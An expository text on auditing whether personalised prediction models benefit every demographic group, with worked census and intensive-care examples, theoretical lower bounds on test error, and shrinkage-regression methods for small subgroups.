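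Monteiro Paes and colleagues give an example that uses census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained a logistic regression with and without sex, race and immigration status as inputs, then audited both versions on 24,720 other people in eight groups. Adding these inputs lowered overall error from 19.5% to 19.3%. Among the 667 non-white resident men, error rose from 21.6% to 24.4%, so the benefit of personalisation was −2.8 points. Error also rose by 0.3 to 1.2 points in five other groups. It fell only in the two groups of white men, who made up 65% of the people in the audit.

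### A 2-point gain in a group of 200

The loss of 2.8 points amounts to about 19 men, so chance could account for some of it. The amount that chance could explain depends on how often the two models disagree.

Suppose a personalised model is 2 percentage points more accurate than the generic one in a group of 200 people, and the models disagree on 20 of them. On a yes-or-no question, exactly one model is right whenever they disagree. Two percent of 200 is 4 people, so the personalised model must be right for 12 of the 20 and the generic model for the other 8.

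Each person scores +1 if only the personalised model is right, −1 if only the other model is right, and 0 otherwise. The variance of these scores is 0.10 − 0.02² = 0.0996, so the standard error of the 2-point gain is √(0.0996/200), or 2.2 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.4 to +6.4 points. McNemar's test, one of the procedures that Monteiro Paes and colleagues mention, uses only the 20 disagreements. If the two models were equally good, the personalised model would still be right in at least 12 of the 20 about 25% of the time.

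If the models disagreed on 60 people instead of 20, the interval would run from −5.6 to +9.6 points. With 20 disagreements per 200 people, the group would need about 960 people for the interval around a 2-point gain to exclude zero.

Checking several groups makes this harder. If eight groups of 200 all truly gain 2 points, at least one will appear to lose in about three audits out of four. In the census example, if the models disagree on 10% of people, the interval for non-white resident men is −5.2 to −0.4 points. But this group had the worst result of the eight, and allowing for that widens the interval to −6.1 to +0.5. The group also lost 2.0 points on the training data, which makes a real loss more likely.

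### The test and its error bound

Monteiro Paes and colleagues set up the audit as a choice between two hypotheses:

- H₀: γ < 0, so at least one group loses.
- H₁: γ ≥ ε, so every group gains at least ε.

The auditor chooses ε, for example 1 percentage point, and assumes that the true benefit is not between 0 and ε, because no test can reliably separate a tiny gain from a tiny loss. The simplest rule is to accept H₁ if the estimated benefit exceeds ε.

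An auditor can make two errors: approving a model that harms some group, and rejecting one that helps them all. The theorem gives a lower bound on the probability of error P_e for every possible rule:

min over Ψ of max over P, Q of P_e ≥ 1 − (1/√d) · (1 + 4ε²)^(m/2)

Here n is the total number of people, d is the number of groups, and m is the number of people in each group, which is n/d rounded down. Ψ is any rule that uses the audit data and the two models to decide between H₀ and H₁. P is a population in which H₀ is true, and Q is one in which H₁ is true. The left side is therefore the error of the best rule on the two populations that are hardest to tell apart.

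The paper defines P_e as the average of the two error rates, but the proof by Monteiro Paes and colleagues uses their sum. The bound can only be right for the sum, because the formula can give almost 100%, while the best rule's average error can never exceed the 50% of a coin toss. The figures below from this theorem are therefore sums, and 100% means no better than guessing.

The proof compares a population in which no group is harmed with one in which a single randomly chosen group is harmed. The auditor has to detect whether one of the d groups is harmed without knowing which one it would be. In both populations the two models disagree about every person, which makes chance differences as large as possible.

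### Nineteen attributes and eight billion people

Nineteen yes-or-no attributes define 2¹⁹ = 524,288 groups. If the audit included all 8 billion people on Earth, split equally among these groups, each group would have about 15,259 people. For a gain of 1 point, (1 + 4ε²)^(m/2) is about 21 and √d is about 724, so the bound is 1 − 21/724, or 97%. The best possible test is therefore barely better than guessing in the worst case. With 18 attributes, the groups are twice as large and the bound is only 13%.

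Fifteen thousand people might be enough to check one group, but they are too few to pick out the one group that really loses 1 point among half a million. When the models disagree about everyone, the standard error of a group's gain is 1/√15,259, or 0.81 points, so a true loss of 1 point is only 1.2 standard errors from zero. Among the half a million groups with no true change, about 57,000 would appear to lose at least 1 point by chance, and the largest apparent loss would be nearly 4 points.

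Rearranging the theorem shows how many people each group needs before the bound falls to 50%:

m ≥ ln(d/4) / ln(1 + 4ε²)

For ε = 1 point and 524,288 groups, this is about 29,500 people per group, or 15.4 billion in total. The number per group grows slowly with the number of groups but falls with roughly the square of the gain. Three yes-or-no attributes make 8 groups, which need about 1,730 people each. A fourth makes 16 groups, which need about 3,470 each, or 55,000 in total. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore conclude that a dataset of 50,000 people, a common size in medicine, supports at most three such attributes.

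They also offer a rule of thumb that the number of people per group should exceed the number of groups. With 8 billion people, this would allow 16 attributes, which is fairly close to the theorem's limit. But the rule doesn't account for the size of the gain, and its minimum is much too low when there are few groups. For 8 groups, it requires only 9 people in each, while verifying a 1-point gain requires at least 1,730.

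An auditor could estimate the benefit instead of testing for it. With the same 8 billion people, the paper's limit is then higher, at 25 attributes, but it allows a typical error of 5 points, which is too large to confirm a 1-point gain.

### What the worst case leaves open

A model with 19 attributes may well improve predictions for every group, and none of this is evidence that personalisation fails. The theorem concerns only whether an auditor could confirm a gain for every group without assuming anything about the population. An auditor may still be able to show that one named group gains, or that people gain on average.

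Real populations are usually easier to audit than the worst case. When Monteiro Paes and colleagues resampled real datasets, they estimated the benefit more accurately than the worst-case limit for estimation, though often not by much. But the theorem is optimistic in assuming that groups are the same size. Real groups vary in size, and the smallest ones determine how reliable the audit is.

How much the models disagree matters most. The assumption that they disagree about everyone is extreme, because two models that differ only in a few inputs will give most people the same prediction. A later version of the theorem allows calculations for models that disagree less.

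### The extension to regression and explanations

Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025), in *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, extended the bound to unequal groups and to models that predict a quantity, such as days in hospital. For groups of equal size it becomes

average error ≥ ½ · (1 − √(Cᵐ − 1) / (2√d)).

This version uses the average of the two error rates, so guessing gives an error of 50%. C measures how much one person's result helps distinguish a gain of ε from no gain. For a yes-or-no task in which the models disagree about everyone, C is 1 + ε². For a regression task in which individual gains follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, it is e^(ε²/σ²).

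Cornelis and colleagues repeated the calculation for 8 billion people and found a limit of 17 attributes instead of 19. The main reason is that the original proof used a loss of 2ε rather than ε for the harmed group, which made that group easier to find.

The formula gives the following minimum error rates, in per cent, for ε = 0.01. The regression columns assume σ = 0.1.

| People in the audit | Yes-or-no task, 1 attribute | Yes-or-no task, 3 attributes | Regression, 1 attribute | Regression, 3 attributes |
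|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49 | 50 | 36 | 47 |
| 1,000 | 46 | 49 | 0 | 36 |
| 10,000 | 36 | 47 | 0 | 0 |

A zero means only that the theorem does not rule out a reliable test. Cornelis and colleagues conclude that gains are harder to verify in yes-or-no tasks than in regression. Much of that difference comes from the assumption about how often the two models disagree. If they disagree on 10% of people, C is 1 + ε²/0.1, the 36% for 10,000 people and one attribute drops to 0, and the limit for 8 billion people rises from 17 attributes to 20. An auditor should therefore measure the rate of disagreement before concluding that a test would be unreliable.

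The same bound applies to explanations. Many clinical systems show which inputs mattered most to a prediction, and Cornelis and colleagues score these explanations in two ways. An explanation scores well on sufficiency if the prediction stays the same when the model receives only the most important inputs, and on comprehensiveness if the prediction changes when those inputs are removed. Personalisation can alter either score without changing accuracy. For example, a pneumonia model might already be perfect using X-ray findings alone. Adding a blood count would leave it perfect but could split the explanation between two inputs, making it less clear which one determined the prediction.

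The test used intensive care records from 13,337 patients, divided into four groups by age and race. When the model predicted whether a stay would exceed three days, personalisation raised overall accuracy by 0.26 points but lowered it by 2.16 points for the 696 younger non-white patients. Both explanation scores improved for those patients. The minimum error for a gain of 0.2 points was above 40%, so no test could reliably confirm a gain that small for every group. The assumption about disagreement makes little difference here, because the minimum error would still be about 45% if the models disagreed on 10% of patients.

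When the model predicted the length of stay itself, the smallest gain in sufficiency was 0.191 and the smallest gain in prediction was 0.0021. The sufficiency gain could not be tested reliably, despite being larger, because individual results varied so much that the lower bound on the error exceeded 40%. For prediction the bound was under 5%, and Cornelis and colleagues accepted that every group gained. But the smallest gain only just exceeded their threshold of 0.0020, which is equivalent to about 0.06 days per patient. This is weak evidence that every group gained, even though the theorem does not rule out a reliable test.

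### Assuming that groups have something in common

All these bounds treat each group as if the others contained no information about it. An auditor can get much tighter estimates by assuming some structure, for example that the gain from personalisation is a baseline plus a separate effect for each attribute. With 19 binary attributes, the auditor then has to estimate 20 numbers instead of 524,288. If 50,000 people divide evenly on every attribute and the models disagree on 10% of those people, the 95% interval for any one group's gain is about ±1.2 points, even for groups with no members in the data.

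However, the assumption can be wrong. In the constructed example with 101 people, personalisation harmed only young women, and no sum of an age effect and a sex effect describes that pattern.

Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, proposed a method that leaves room for such exceptions. It starts with the ordinary estimate Z_a for each group a, such as the model's accuracy in that group. It then fits a regression to these estimates, with one input for each single attribute value, one for each complete combination, and optionally others such as the group's average number of earlier hospital visits. The fit minimises

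Σ (1/σ_a²) · (prediction for group a − Z_a)² + λ · (sum of the absolute sizes of the coefficients),

where σ_a² is the variance of Z_a, so small groups count for less. If λ is 0, the regression returns each group's own estimate. If λ is very large, every group gets the same value. Herlihy and colleagues choose λ by cross-validation, which means fitting on part of the data and checking on the rest. This is shrinkage again, applied to the audit instead of the model.

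The regression was tested on a model that predicts which diabetes patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Each audit sampled 5,000 hospital admissions from a much larger set, which provided nearly exact values to compare the estimates with. Dividing patients by age, sex and race gave 32 groups, almost half of them with fewer than 25 people. One audit included only six Hispanic women over 80. The regression was much more accurate than estimating each group separately, especially for small groups, though two older shrinkage methods did about as well. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower than those of the separate estimates and still contained the true value about as often as they should. Separate estimates would need about 56% more data to narrow their intervals by 20%.

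That helps, but not nearly enough to check every group. Herlihy and colleagues could draw no conclusion about differences between groups in the share of returning patients that the model missed, because the intervals were still too wide. They also measured one model's performance, not its gain over another model, although an auditor could apply the same regression to gains.

Shrinkage can misjudge an unusual group, as it did for single averages, and in an audit this could hide the harm the auditor is looking for. Suppose a small group's own data show a loss of 5 points, while other groups gain 2 on average. If the method gives the group's own data a weight of 0.2, it reports a gain of 0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × 2 = 0.6 points.

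Herlihy and colleagues' second test, on speech recognition, shows how easily an auditor can overestimate how much evidence they have. The test used 4,282 recordings from only 105 speakers. When they treated every recording as independent, errors seemed to depend on particular combinations of race and gender, but when they first averaged each speaker's recordings, separate effects of race and gender were enough to explain the differences. In an audit of a chatbot or a hospital model, the relevant sample size is likewise closer to the number of people than to the number of requests or visits.

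### Fewer groups or a weaker promise

An auditor can also test only a few groups, chosen before seeing any results so that groups that did badly can't be left out. Suppose every group truly gains 2 points and the models disagree on 10% of people. The auditor wants at most a 5% chance of approving a model that harms some group, and an 80% chance of approving a model with these gains. With eight groups, each needs about 3,160 people, or 25,000 in total. With two groups, each needs about 2,090, or 4,200 in total. However, with fewer, broader groups, the auditor could miss a loss for older women if women as a whole gain.

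A hospital could instead make a weaker promise, that no group loses more than 5 points rather than that every group gains at least 1. This is mathematically the same kind of test, but the larger margin lowers the minimum for eight groups in the original theorem from about 1,730 people per group to 70. The hospital would then have to tell patients that some of them might lose a few points.

Claiming only an average gain doesn't require checking individual groups, but even that claim can be hard to support. If the two census models disagree on 5% of people, an audit of almost 25,000 people gives a 95% interval of −0.1 to +0.5 points for the overall gain of 0.2 points, which includes zero. A hospital that plans to give the generic model to any group that personalisation harms would still have to find out which groups those are.
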